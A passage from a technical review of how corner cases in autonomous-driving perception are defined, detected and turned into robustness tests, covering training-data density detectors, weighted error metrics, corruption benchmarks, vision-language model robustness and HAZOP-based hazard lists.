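Overtaking a cyclist is a corner case in the five-level scheme, even if the training videos are full of cyclists and the network detects every one. A definition based on gaps in the training data would then exclude it, and so would one based on the network's expected errors. The choice of definition determines which recordings a developer pays people to label and when a monitor in the car should raise an alarm.

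### Examples that a film crew could stage

Breitenstein and colleagues describe a sudden lane change in which a car slightly ahead on the left moves over without signalling, on a busy road with several lanes and fast traffic. Two drivers could stage this on a test track, and any driver can understand the description. Deciding whether a scene belongs on a list of such examples doesn't require a trained network, so developers can write the list before they have built anything, and a buyer can use it to compare networks from different suppliers.

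Bogdoll and colleagues propose a machine-readable form of description. Their description of a pedestrian in a costume records that the person is standing next to the road and facing the car. If developers described their training images in the same terms, they could search for gaps, such as costumed pedestrians who are walking. Test cars could also save a recording when a scene matches a description. In 2021 these were proposals for research, not working tools.

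The main weakness of defining hard cases by examples is that people list what they find difficult themselves. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem about a benchmark for which two people independently picked out abnormal images. It points out that images hard for humans need not be hard for a network. A network can also fail on images that humans find easy. In Ceccarelli and Secci's tests, colour fringes ruined the detectors' performance but left the cars plainly visible to a human, and few people would have put such fringes on a list of dangerous situations.

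### The traffic-jam objection

Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as a collective anomaly. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, by Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), objects that Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in such traffic. (A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, but the driver must take over on request.) The training data for these systems presumably contain many jams, so an empty motorway would be more unusual than a jam relative to those data.

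The objection is right about the example but is weaker against the scheme as a whole. Breitenstein and colleagues define a collective anomaly as known objects in an unseen quantity, and "unseen" already refers to the training data, so a traffic jam is not an anomaly for a system trained on traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the example to Bogdoll and colleagues, but it appears in the 2021 list by Breitenstein and colleagues. The objection still applies in part, because "collective anomaly" means little without a named training set, and the list doesn't name one.

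### Corner cases as gaps in the training data

Schmidt and colleagues start from the training set instead. Let D be the set of training images with their labels, and P_D the distribution they form. A new image x with the correct label y is a corner case if and only if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0.

They distinguish two kinds.

- **Semantic:** an unfamiliar object appears in an image that otherwise looks familiar. P_D(y) ≈ 0 and P_D(part of x) ≈ 0, while P_D(x) > 0.
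- **Covariate:** the whole image looks unfamiliar, but its contents are known. P_D(x) ≈ 0, while P_D(y) > 0.

For a network trained on Cityscapes, the bear in the street is a semantic shift, and fog and pixel errors are covariate shifts. Schmidt and colleagues set most of the scenario level aside because a single image doesn't contain the necessary information. For example, a driver slows down near parked cars because children might run out, and this knowledge has to come from earlier images or experience.

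This definition is appealing because it doesn't require a list of hard cases or an opinion about what is difficult. It also implies a remedy, since developers can remove a corner case by adding suitable data.

The formulas can't be taken literally, because a part of an image occurs whenever the whole does, so the whole can't be more probable than the part. Schmidt and colleagues presumably mean that the street would look normal without the bear. The fallen tree fits neither kind well, since its label, vegetation, is common in the training data and the street around it looks as usual. Schmidt and colleagues group the scene level with the semantic cases in their text but mark it mainly as covariate in their overview table.

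### A detector for both kinds

For semantic cases, Schmidt and colleagues use two existing segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former. At each pixel, these networks output an amount of evidence κ for every class, and the uncertainty is

u = K / Σ κ_k,

where K is the number of classes. If all 19 classes have a κ of 1, u is 1. If the κ for road rises to 172, the sum is 190 and u falls to 0.1. Unlike softmax probabilities, the evidence can be low for every class at once. Schmidt and colleagues checked this part only by eye, on photographs in which both networks picked out a bear and a frisbee, and otherwise rely on the networks' earlier evaluations.

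The detector for covariate cases works on the image as a whole.

1. The first part of the segmentation network turns each training image into a grid of features.
2. The detector averages each feature over the grid, which leaves one list of numbers per image.
3. It fits a density model, a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, to these lists.
4. It flags a new image if its list falls where the density is low.

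A variant replaces the density model with the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. Schmidt and colleagues also averaged the uncertainty u over all pixels as a simple alternative. The table gives the AUROC in percent, with Cityscapes as the normal data.

| Unfamiliar images | Density model | Average uncertainty (U3HS) |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (fog, night, rain, snow) | 99.9 | 29.5 |
| Indian streets | 99.8 | 9.5 |
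| A2D2, another German dataset | 99.9 | 37.0 |
| Rain added to Cityscapes | 99.1 | 44.6 |
| Fog added to Cityscapes | 84.5 | 50.2 |

An AUROC below 50% means that the unfamiliar images usually had lower uncertainty than the normal ones, so a monitor that relied on average confidence would have done worse than chance. Roughly nine times out of ten, U3HS gave a random Indian street image lower uncertainty than a random Cityscapes image. Schmidt and colleagues explain that the model's uncertainty output suits small unknown objects, and that averaging removes information about where in the image the uncertainty is.

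The density model's near-perfect results may partly reflect differences between cameras as well as streets. Schmidt and colleagues included A2D2 as a minor shift, yet the model separates it from Cityscapes as cleanly as it separates India. They also suspect that camera differences affect the scores. Artificial rain and fog avoid this problem because the underlying images come from Cityscapes. Rain remains easy to detect, but the result for fog drops to 84.5%, or 85.1% with the distance variant.

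That figure is an average over three fog densities.

| β per metre | AUROC | mIoU, Prior2Former | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.8% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 87.2% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 98.5% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

The detector mostly misses fog that does little harm. Schmidt and colleagues argue that their definition predicts this, because light fog resembles the clear training images and its probability is not close to zero. The pattern is encouraging, but it was tested on only one kind of shift, at three densities. They give no segmentation scores for the other datasets, so the A2D2 images, which the detector flags almost every time, may hardly affect the network.

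Schmidt and colleagues imitated sensor faults by adding Gaussian noise at 50 strengths and white boxes in 20 sizes. Detection almost always improved as the damage grew, with rank correlations between severity and AUROC of 0.99 for noise and above 0.99 for boxes. The boxes covered between 0.7% and 11.9% of the image. Larger boxes gave a perfect score, and they left out smaller ones because the detector didn't find them reliably. In a Cityscapes image, 0.7% is about 14,700 pixels, or a square 121 pixels wide. A pedestrian 50 metres from the Lost and Found camera is 78 pixels high, so a white square too small for reliable detection could hide one completely.

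Schmidt and colleagues also added fog to Lost and Found to test what happens when both kinds of corner case coincide. The AP of U3HS for obstacles fell from 55.8% in clear air to 50.1% in the densest fog, and its false-alarm rate at 95% detection rose from 26.1% to 40.8%. But Prior2Former's AP rose slightly, from 66.6% to 69.6%, so an image that is abnormal in two ways isn't necessarily harder than one that is abnormal in one. Fog may have hidden distant clutter that would otherwise have caused false alarms, while obstacles near the car kept most of their contrast.

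### Corner cases as expected errors

A gap in the training data can't explain every failure, for example when a network misses the pedestrian in green in front of a green hedge. The 2024 extension that divided the method layer into levels defines corner cases by such errors. A relevant input x is a corner case if

E[w(x, y, c) · loss] > τ.

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the expectation E is over the labels y that the input could have. The weight w represents how much an error matters in the circumstances c, such as the distance to the object. The developer chooses the threshold τ.

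Suppose a network labels a dark shape in the lane as road, and 30% of such shapes are people. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a correct one as 0, the expected loss is 0.3. A developer might multiply this loss by a weight of 2 when the shape is 15 metres away and 0.2 when it is 150 metres away, which gives 0.6 and 0.06. If the threshold τ is 0.25, only the nearby shape is a corner case.

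Defining a corner case by expected error comes closest to what developers want to know, because it ranks cases by the harm they could do. An input also stops being a corner case once the network has learned to handle it, so the set of corner cases changes during training.

In a moving car, however, there are no correct labels, so the software must estimate the expected loss from the network's own probabilities. If the network gives the dark shape only a 2% chance of being a person, the estimate at 15 metres is 0.02 × 2, or 0.04. The true value is still 0.6, but the network's large error puts the estimate far below the threshold, so the software misses the case. Calibration helps only while the road resembles the calibration data. Labelled test images avoid the problem because developers can measure the actual loss.

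The formal definition also conflicts with the verbal description that accompanies it. The description covers cases where more training data should help, but the formula uses the loss of the best possible predictor. That predictor would easily recognise a bear, so the bear would never qualify, while a truly ambiguous three-wheeler would always qualify, however much data the developers added. It therefore makes more sense to apply the formula to the network in use.

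Which cases count as hard also depends heavily on the weight. In the extension's two-class toy example, the unweighted loss was highest along the border between the classes, but the interesting cases were elsewhere. A hand-chosen weight moved the peak to those cases. Schmidt and colleagues object to such definitions because the weights are ambiguous and the outcome depends on a specific model.

### Weighting the errors in a test

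The 2023 paper on relevance, which Breitenstein wrote with seven colleagues, shows how developers could set such weights for segmentation. It changes the IoU to

IoU_w = Σ TP / (Σ TP + Σ w(i) · (FP + FN)),

where the sums run over the pixels i. The weight applies only to wrong pixels. With 47 correct and 53 wrong pixels, the ordinary IoU is 47/100, or 0.47. Suppose the wrong pixels belong to a nearby person, and that distance contributes a weight of 1 and the class "person" a weight of 2. The average is 1.5, and the weighted IoU is 47/(47 + 79.5), or 0.37.

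The full version combines five criteria:

- the number of people in the surrounding part of the image
- the network's uncertainty
- how unusual the location is for the predicted class
- the time a car at 50 km/h would take to reach the point
- the cost of the injuries that the confusion could cause

In one test, the researchers took a segmented image and relabelled part of a person as road. The ordinary mIoU was 60.7%, close to the 61.5% of an average image, so the error didn't stand out. The weighted mIoU was 56.0%. They don't report the weighted score before the change, so it's unclear how much of the gap between the two scores comes from the missing person. On the whole Cityscapes validation set, the two measures were almost equal, at 80.2% and 80.4%.

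The weighted measure therefore highlights small errors in dangerous places without changing the overall results much. It is less suitable as independent evidence that an image is a corner case, because its weights already include uncertainty and unusual location.

### Where the definitions disagree

All three definitions would count a bear just ahead of the car if the network mislabels it. They differ on many other situations.

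| Situation | Listed as an example? | Improbable in the training data? | High expected error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam, system trained on jams | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Light fog, network trained in clear weather | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
| Bear 300 metres away | Yes | Yes | Not after weighting |
| Nearby pedestrian in green in front of a hedge | No | No | Yes |
| Overtaking a cyclist, familiar from training | Yes | No | Not for perception |

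Li and colleagues required both novelty and a risk of collision for their CODA dataset, and they took novelty as a sign that an object would be difficult to detect. The main dispute between the data-based and error-based definitions is whether novelty indicates difficulty.

### Improbable in which representation?

No new photograph matches a training image pixel for pixel, so every new image would have zero probability if a developer simply counted matches. A detector must instead estimate how densely the training images lie around the new one, and the answer depends on how it represents them. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this is a problem even when the density is known exactly. If a function f converts x into a new representation, the density becomes

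p(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

in one dimension. Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density.

Suppose a detector represents each image only by its average brightness x, which ranges from 0 to 1 with probability density 2x, so bright images are more common than dark ones. The table compares a dark image with a bright one.

| Representation | Density of dark image (x = 0.1) | Density of bright image (x = 0.9) |
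|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

All three representations contain the same information, since x can be recovered from x² or x⁴. Yet the dark image looks rare in one, ordinary in another and extremely typical in the last. An object's correct class, by contrast, doesn't depend on the photograph's file format. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that developers must state their assumptions about what counts as normal. They chose their transformations to show the problem, and practical ones may behave better. But the features inside a segmentation network are also a transformation of the image, and they are trained for segmentation rather than for measuring how typical an image is.

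*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks. Using distances between its features to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier had never needed to tell dogs from cats. With larger classifiers, restricting the distance to the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse on others, and a developer doesn't know in advance which kind the system will encounter. These experiments used ordinary photographs, so the size of the effect may differ on street scenes.

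Schmidt and colleagues' detector works well for strong weather effects, so its features evidently reflect them. But the features come from a trained network. If developers retrain the network, the features and the estimated density change too, so the data-based definition is independent of the model only in theory.

A type of object can remain a corner case even after images of it are added to the training data. A single photograph of a bear, for instance, probably won't teach the network to recognise bears.

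### Do unusual inputs cause the errors?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's task is to catch wrong answers, and that looking for unusual inputs is only a substitute. They illustrate this by brightening small photographs of animals and vehicles. A classifier's accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, and 37.9% at a factor of 4. A monitor that rejected every image at a factor of 2 as abnormal would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one, while a monitor that accepted every original image as normal would let through the 6.3% that the classifier gets wrong.

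In a comparison of six monitors on 27 sets of unusual images with two types of network, very good scores for detecting unusual inputs could give a false impression of safety. These scores also did not indicate which monitor was best at catching the network's errors. Detecting unusual inputs and catching errors are closer tasks when an object belongs to an unknown class, because the network can't give a correct answer.

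*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) also found, using medical images, that feature-based detectors were better than confidence-based ones at identifying unusual inputs but worse at identifying wrong predictions. A developer who chooses a monitor by its AUROC for detecting unusual images may therefore choose the wrong one for preventing errors.

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested segmentation networks on driving scenes with bad weather, lens flare, raindrops on the lens, altered backgrounds and unknown objects. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports one score for detecting unknown objects and another for accuracy and reliable confidence on known classes. The two scores had a correlation of −0.05 across the submissions, so networks that were better at detecting unknown objects were no more likely to be reliable on known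 ones.

These results favour expected error as the measure of a hard case, but it is a poor basis for a permanent collection of cases. Guérin and colleagues note that another network will usually make different errors, even if only its weights have changed. After each retraining, developers must therefore run their recordings through the network again to find the current corner cases. This is easy with labelled recordings, and developers need the results anyway to choose new training data. A list of examples works better for a buyer comparing two suppliers, who needs cases that depend on neither supplier's network. The density of the training data is most useful in the moving car, where there are no labels and an overconfident network can't be relied on to detect its own errors.

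### Are the higher levels harder to detect?

Breitenstein and colleagues expect detection to get harder from the pixel level up to the scenario level. None of these studies tests this directly, but several are relevant.

The 2023 paper on relevance reports the mIoU of a segmentation network by type of corner case. Domain-level images had by far the lowest score, 54.1%, and object-level images the highest, 80.1%. The other types scored between 76.2% and 79.5%. This doesn't match the order of the levels, but it is weak evidence against that order because there were only three images of each type and the hardware cases were simulated. The scores also measure how well the network segments an image, not how hard it is to notice that something is wrong. Segmentation can be poor even when the problem is obvious, as in dense fog.

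The BRAVO results allow a better comparison. In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) trained two small networks on Cityscapes in the same way. One had been pretrained with DeiT III on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the other with DINOv2 on a much larger collection. The scores combine several measures, and higher is better.

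| Level | Test images | DeiT III | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Lens flare | 71.4 | 70.6 |
| Pixel | Raindrops on the lens | 65.6 | 72.9 |
| Domain | ACDC | 58.8 | 66.9 |
| Object | Real unknown objects | 50.1 | 83.1 |
| Scene | Altered backgrounds | 65.1 | 70.2 |

Scores can be compared fairly within each row but not fully between rows, because the row for real unknown objects measures only detection, while the others measure segmentation and confidence. Better pretraining made almost no difference to the score for flare, but it added 33 points for unknown objects, which went from the worst result to the best. How hard a level is seems to depend heavily on the network, and a fixed order of levels can't reflect that.

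Severity matters at least as much. In tests by Schmidt and colleagues, the AUROC for fog, a domain-level shift, ranged from 67.8% to 98.5%. At the pixel level, the same detector found large white boxes perfectly but small ones unreliably. Results vary just as widely at the scenario level, where De Vita and colleagues' gradient score was nearly perfect for imminent collisions during merging but much weaker for traffic in new cities and bad weather.

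The order still plausibly reflects how much information a detector needs, but there is little evidence that it predicts how often detectors will succeed. A proper test would run one network on cases from every level at several severities and compare detection rates at the same number of false alarms per hour. Until someone runs that test, developers should not assume that a low-level case, such as a small white patch over a pedestrian, will be easy to detect.

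## How does a taxonomy become a robustness test?

A category such as "global outlier" covers countless images, but a developer can test a network only on particular ones. To make a test, the developer must choose a form of the category, such as overexposure, set its strength, obtain the images and decide what result is good enough. Most published tests use a corruption suite, a set of artificial degradations that software applies to existing recordings. Suites take little effort to run and are repeatable, but they work mainly for the pixel and domain levels. Tests for the other levels usually start from lists of hazards or from descriptions of situations that a simulator can run.

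### How a corruption suite works

Many test suites follow ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ordinary photographs. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to detectors that use cameras, lidar or both.

1. They take labelled recordings that the detectors did not train on.
2. For each corruption, they write a function with an adjustable strength.
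3. They apply it to every recording at five strengths and keep the original labels.
4. They run the same trained detectors on all versions and compare the scores with those on clean data.

Nobody has to label the new data, because adding fog to a street scene doesn't change which cars are in it. The suite has 27 corruptions. Applying the 24 that suit KITTI turns its 3,769 validation frames into about 452,000. For rain, snow and fog, the lidar functions use physical models of how drops and flakes weaken and scatter laser pulses. For strong sunlight, Dong and colleagues add random errors to lidar points in the direction of the sun.

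Real recordings of bad weather would be more convincing than simulated weather, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization* (2024) points out that the severity of the weather in them is fixed and often undocumented. A simulation can vary the severity on the same street.

Dong and colleagues sort their corruptions into five groups, which match the Breitenstein levels only roughly.

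| Group | Number | Examples | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight | Domain (pixel for sunlight) |
| Sensor | 10 | Image noise, missing lidar points | Pixel |
| Motion | 3 | Motion blur, errors in correcting for the car's own motion | Pixel |
| Object | 8 | Skewed or rotated cars, lidar points missing from a car | Object, loosely |
| Alignment | 2 | Camera and lidar out of position or out of step | None |

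The name "object" is misleading here because this group contains no unknown objects, such as a bear. A skewed car, for example, keeps the label "car".

Suites for lidar alone use other groupings. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) distinguishes weather, measurement noise and differences between devices. *Robo3D* (2023) has eight types of corruption, including wet ground and missing beams, and *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) has 25 types at six severities. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that corrupts the camera and lidar data of nuScenes together. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tests software that draws road maps against 13 kinds of sensor failure, six of which affect the camera and lidar at once.

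### Relative corruption error and resilience rate

Dong and colleagues measure robustness by the share of the clean score that a detector loses, the relative corruption error,

RCE = (AP_clean − AP_corrupted) / AP_clean.

The lidar detector PV-RCNN had an AP for cars of 84.4 on clean KITTI data and 72.6 on average over all corruptions and strengths. Its RCE is the 11.8-point drop divided by 84.4, or 14%.

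Other suites report the share that a detector keeps, the resilience rate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, who call it the resilience score, use three severities,

resilience = (score₁ + score₂ + score₃) / (3 × clean score).

If a detector scores 40 on clean data and 34, 28 and 19 as fog thickens, its resilience rate is 81/120, or 0.675. Its RCE is 0.325, since the two add up to one when they cover the same tests.

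A detector that scored 27 at all three severities would also get 0.675, despite being worse in light fog and better in dense fog. That difference matters a great deal to a developer whose car will stop driving itself in dense fog.

A relative measure can also rank detectors in the wrong order. *RESBev* (2026) tests networks that map the surroundings as seen from above, with and without a component added for robustness. The table shows IoU in percent under three strengths of simulated snow, a corruption absent from the component's training data.

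| Network | Clean | Snow 1 | Snow 2 | Snow 3 | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 17.7 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 0.31 |
| LSS with the component | 33.3 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 0.85 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 22.9 | 16.8 | 12.6 | 0.31 |
| SimpleBEV with the component | 55.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 33.8 | 0.60 |

With the component, LSS has a much higher resilience rate than SimpleBEV, but SimpleBEV produces the better map at every strength of snow. SimpleBEV loses more because it starts from a higher score. The scores in snow are therefore the better basis for choosing between the two, and the resilience rate is useful only for seeing how much room for improvement remains. The scores with the component hardly change as the snow gets heavier, which suggests that the networks then rely on something other than the damaged images, perhaps earlier frames.

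### What the suites found

Dong and colleagues ran 24 detectors. The table shows the mAP of three of them on nuScenes.

| Test | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Narrowed lidar view | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Error in motion correction | – | 11.0 | 27.6 |
| Average over all corruptions | 22.8 | 49.8 | 61.0 |
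| RCE | 45% | 16% | 11% |

Camera-only detectors did worst, and detectors that used both camera and lidar usually still performed adequately when only one sensor was corrupted. When a corruption affected both sensors, using both could be worse than using lidar alone. In simulated snow on KITTI, a lidar-only detector called SECOND scored 52.3, while Focals Conv, which also uses a camera and is better on clean data, scored 34.8.

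The averages depend on which corruptions the suite contains. Eight of the 27 corruptions lower BEVFusion's score by less than two points each. Without them, the same detector's RCE would be 15% instead of 11%. The averages in the table also cover different corruptions for different detectors, because a camera detector can't be tested on lidar corruptions.

The strength of each corruption matters just as much. A lidar on nuScenes takes a twentieth of a second per sweep, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres, so software has to correct the points' positions. Dong and colleagues imitate errors in this correction by adding noise to the car's assumed position and rotation, and conclude that motion corruptions do the most harm. But even their weakest setting shifts a point 50 metres from the car by about a metre, and the strongest shifts it by about five. They don't show that errors of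 this size occur in real cars, so their conclusion depends as much on the settings as on the detectors.

Results can also differ between datasets. Snow cut the score of PointPillars, another lidar detector, from 78.4 to 36.5 on KITTI but only from 27.7 to 27.6 on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on nuScenes prepares detectors for bad weather because its recordings include rain. That is plausible, but they also used different software to simulate the lidar snow on each dataset, and nuScenes has a more lenient rule for matching a detection to a real object.

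By 2025, test suites included more combinations of failures. Liu and colleagues tested six detectors that use both camera and lidar on 16 corruptions. Eleven of these affect data from both sensors at once, including six that combine a camera failure with a lidar failure. Lost camera images or missing lidar returns had little effect alone, but together they did serious damage. Mallak and Maalouf found the reverse for many combined changes of environment, where the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses. The difference makes sense, since one sensor can make up for the other's failure only while it still works itself.

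Liu and colleagues also found that a good clean score did not guarantee robustness, whereas Dong and colleagues had found the two closely linked. Part of the disagreement comes from how robustness is measured. IS-Fusion had the best clean score of the six models, 74.0, and kept 62% of it under corruption, while CMT started at 72.9 and kept 67%. In absolute terms, IS-Fusion scored 46 under corruption and CMT scored 49, so IS-Fusion still ranked second of the six. BEVFusion supports Liu and colleagues' finding better, because it ranked fourth on clean data and last on average under corruption.

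### Severity levels are not comparable between suites

A severity of 3 can mean different conditions in different benchmarks. Liu and colleagues use three levels of fog, with visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres, and snowfall from 5 to 70 millimetres per hour. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* illustrates snow at 1 and 2.5 millimetres per hour. A detector could therefore pass the hardest snow test in one suite and fail the easiest one in another.

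Physical units at least let a reader notice this. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) instead uses a scale from 0 to 1 for all 12 of its camera corruptions, with five levels from 0.08 to 0.75. The dataset consists of ten clips from Michigan, each about four seconds long, and 600 corrupted versions. Every clip also has a "sensor health" value, which falls steadily as severity rises. Aher takes this as confirmation that the value is sound, but software calculates it from the severity, so it would fall whether or not it was sound. Counting the pedestrians a detector misses at each level would be more useful, but DRIVE-C has no object labels, so it is better suited to testing monitors that judge image quality. Aher's own monitor tracked severity well for underexposure (correlation 0.77) but not for image noise (−0.16).

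Fog also differs in kind between suites. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* produces it by mixing the image with a cloudy pattern,

I' = (1 − α) I + 255 α M,

where M is the pattern and α, between 0.4 and 0.8, is its opacity. Distance doesn't appear in the formula, so a pedestrian ten metres away can lose as much contrast as one at 100 metres. In real fog, and in Foggy Cityscapes, the distant pedestrian disappears first. Results from this test therefore reveal little about how far ahead a model can see in fog.

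Developers can raise their scores by training on the corruptions. Dong and colleagues tried general methods of varying the training data, such as mixing two images, and gained almost nothing. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead trains lidar detectors on equal numbers of clean and corrupted frames. AP under corruption rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 4.0 points on average over all 12. The test used the same six corruption types and the same severity as the training, so the gain may not extend to other types.

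### Testing models that answer questions

Vision-language models need an additional check, because they can answer many questions about a street without an image of it. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong et al., 2025) tested 12 such models on images with 15 types of corruption and then on the questions alone. The models did about as well without images as with clean ones. In the source dataset, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour, so a model could score well by always choosing it. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for their test. They also found that the models mentioned image corruption only when asked about it.

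A model that ignores the image has a resilience rate of exactly 1, the best possible value. A high rate therefore means little unless the test includes a run without images.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, a more recent example, tested five models on questions from French driving-theory tests. None lost more than 2.2 points of accuracy under glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens. On questions about objects in nuScenes images, however, glare lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%. The theory questions may depend more on knowledge of the rules than on details in the picture, but the study did not check this by running the models without images. Qwen3.5-9B also became more overconfident under glare, as the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on the nuScenes questions grew from 50 to 63 percentage points.

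Models that plan a path by writing out coordinates can fail in another way, by producing text that isn't a valid path. The usual scores leave such cases out, which rewards the model for its worst failures. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, therefore multiply the relative error by a penalty,

(error under corruption / clean error) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs).

If the average error rises from 1.0 to 1.5 metres and 10% of outputs are invalid, the score is 1.65. The penalty for invalid outputs is still mild, because a model with half its outputs invalid but otherwise unaffected would score 1.5, the same as a model whose outputs were all valid but had a 50% larger error.

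*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an Nvidia model that plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving and writes a short explanation of its plan. Over 1,996 clips, the planned path was on average 2.00 metres from the path actually driven. Simulated fog with a visibility of about 100 metres raised this to 2.09 metres, and the strongest image noise raised it to 2.30.

Some individual plans changed a lot, even though these averages are small. Under the strongest noise, the explanation changed in 53% of clips. Across all the corruptions, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures appear to combine the shifts of all 64 points on the path into one length. If so, a typical point moved by about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't.

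Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using a changed explanation as a warning. They identified changes by comparing each explanation with the one for the clean version of the image, but a car in real fog has no clean version. A monitor would need a substitute, such as the explanation from a moment earlier, and explanations may change from one moment to the next even when nothing is wrong.

### Which levels the suites leave empty

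Corruption suites change the recording without changing the street, so the old labels remain correct. For the same reason, the suites cover the five levels unevenly.

| Level | Coverage by corruption suites |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Good: noise, blur, overexposure, blocked lenses, lost cameras |
| Domain | Good for fog, rain, snow and darkness; nothing for a new country |
| Object | Almost empty: distorted versions of familiar objects only |
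| Scene | Empty |
| Scenario | Almost empty: missing or delayed frames, but no change in anyone's behaviour |

Testing for a fallen tree or a sudden demonstration would require new labels. Testing for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a trailer would also require the car to react, and a recording can't show what would have happened if the car had braked. Benchmarks such as Fishyscapes partly cover the object level by pasting unknown objects into images, but they are separate tests with their own scores.

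Even at the pixel level, a test suite covers only the corruptions someone thought to include. Suites often borrow from one another. Aher adapted the corruptions in DRIVE-C from ImageNet-C, and *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* follows another driving benchmark, USB. An effect missing from the earlier suite can easily be missing from the later one. For example, the colour fringes that ruined the detectors' performance in Ceccarelli and Secci's camera tests are in neither DRIVE-C nor the suite by Dong and colleagues.

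### Hazard lists

Safety engineers have an older method for finding what a list has missed, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. They combine each property of a plant, such as the flow through a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and use each combination to ask what could go wrong. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision.

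The method follows light from its sources through the air to the objects, then to the camera and finally the algorithm. Experts consider every property of each of these with every guide word.

| Property | Guide word | Hazard on the road | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a light source | More | Low sun blinds the camera | Pixel |
| Transparency of the air | Less | Fog | Domain |
| Reflectivity of an object | More | A mirrored lorry shows a second street | Object or scene |
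| Position of an object | Other than | A tree lies in the road | Scene |
| Number of objects | More | A crowd fills the street | Scene |

The experts discarded meaningless combinations and kept more than 900 entries. A developer can go through such a list and mark each entry that has at least one image in the test data. The mirrored lorry would probably remain unmarked whichever corruption suite the developer used as test data.

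The list isn't guaranteed to be complete. If nobody lists a property, no guide word will reveal its hazards. Each entry also normally covers only one deviation. Entries don't show how often a hazard occurs or whether a given network handles it poorly.

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) used the method to build the *WildDash* dataset. They grouped the hazards for street images into ten categories, including blur, overexposure, particles in the air, a dirty or reflecting windscreen, things covering the road, and unusual variants of familiar objects. They then looked for real examples, mostly in dashcam videos from around the world, and rated each image as having none, a little or a lot of each hazard. A network therefore gets separate scores for, for example, images with heavy blur and images without blur.

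WildDash's images are real, so their hazards look realistic and occur in natural combinations. But the blurred images show different streets from the sharp ones, so a lower score may be due to the streets rather than the blur. In a corruption suite, the streets match exactly but the hazards are artificial. The first WildDash benchmark also had fewer than 200 test images, so few show any given hazard at its highest rating.

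WildDash includes some images that a network should not be able to interpret, such as ones that don't show a normal street scene. A network gets credit for marking pixels in these images as unknown. A resilience rate gives no credit for this, although reporting failure is often the safest response to an image that has turned white.

### From a description to a simulated drive

Tests at the scene and scenario levels need streets where events take place. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* generates them from an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things that exist and how they can relate to each other. Its "master ontology" has 100 classes, such as vehicle, weather, action and trigger, along with classes for the corner case levels.

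One of its scenarios is a domain shift in which a car drives into dense fog.

1. A designer writes a short script. It names a town in the simulator CARLA, places the test car, and gives the car a speed and ordinary weather to begin with.
2. The script adds a trigger, which fires once the car has travelled a set distance, and an action, which replaces the weather with dense fog.
3. Software converts the script into an ontology for this scenario. It contains 94 individual items, of which 67 are defaults and 27 are new.
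4. A converter translates the ontology into OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format for traffic scenarios.
5. CARLA runs the file, and the fog appears when the car reaches the chosen distance.

Describing a scenario in an ontology, rather than writing the OpenSCENARIO file directly, lets software search the description, combine it with others and vary it. For example, one description can produce 60 drives by combining five fog densities, four speeds and three trigger distances.

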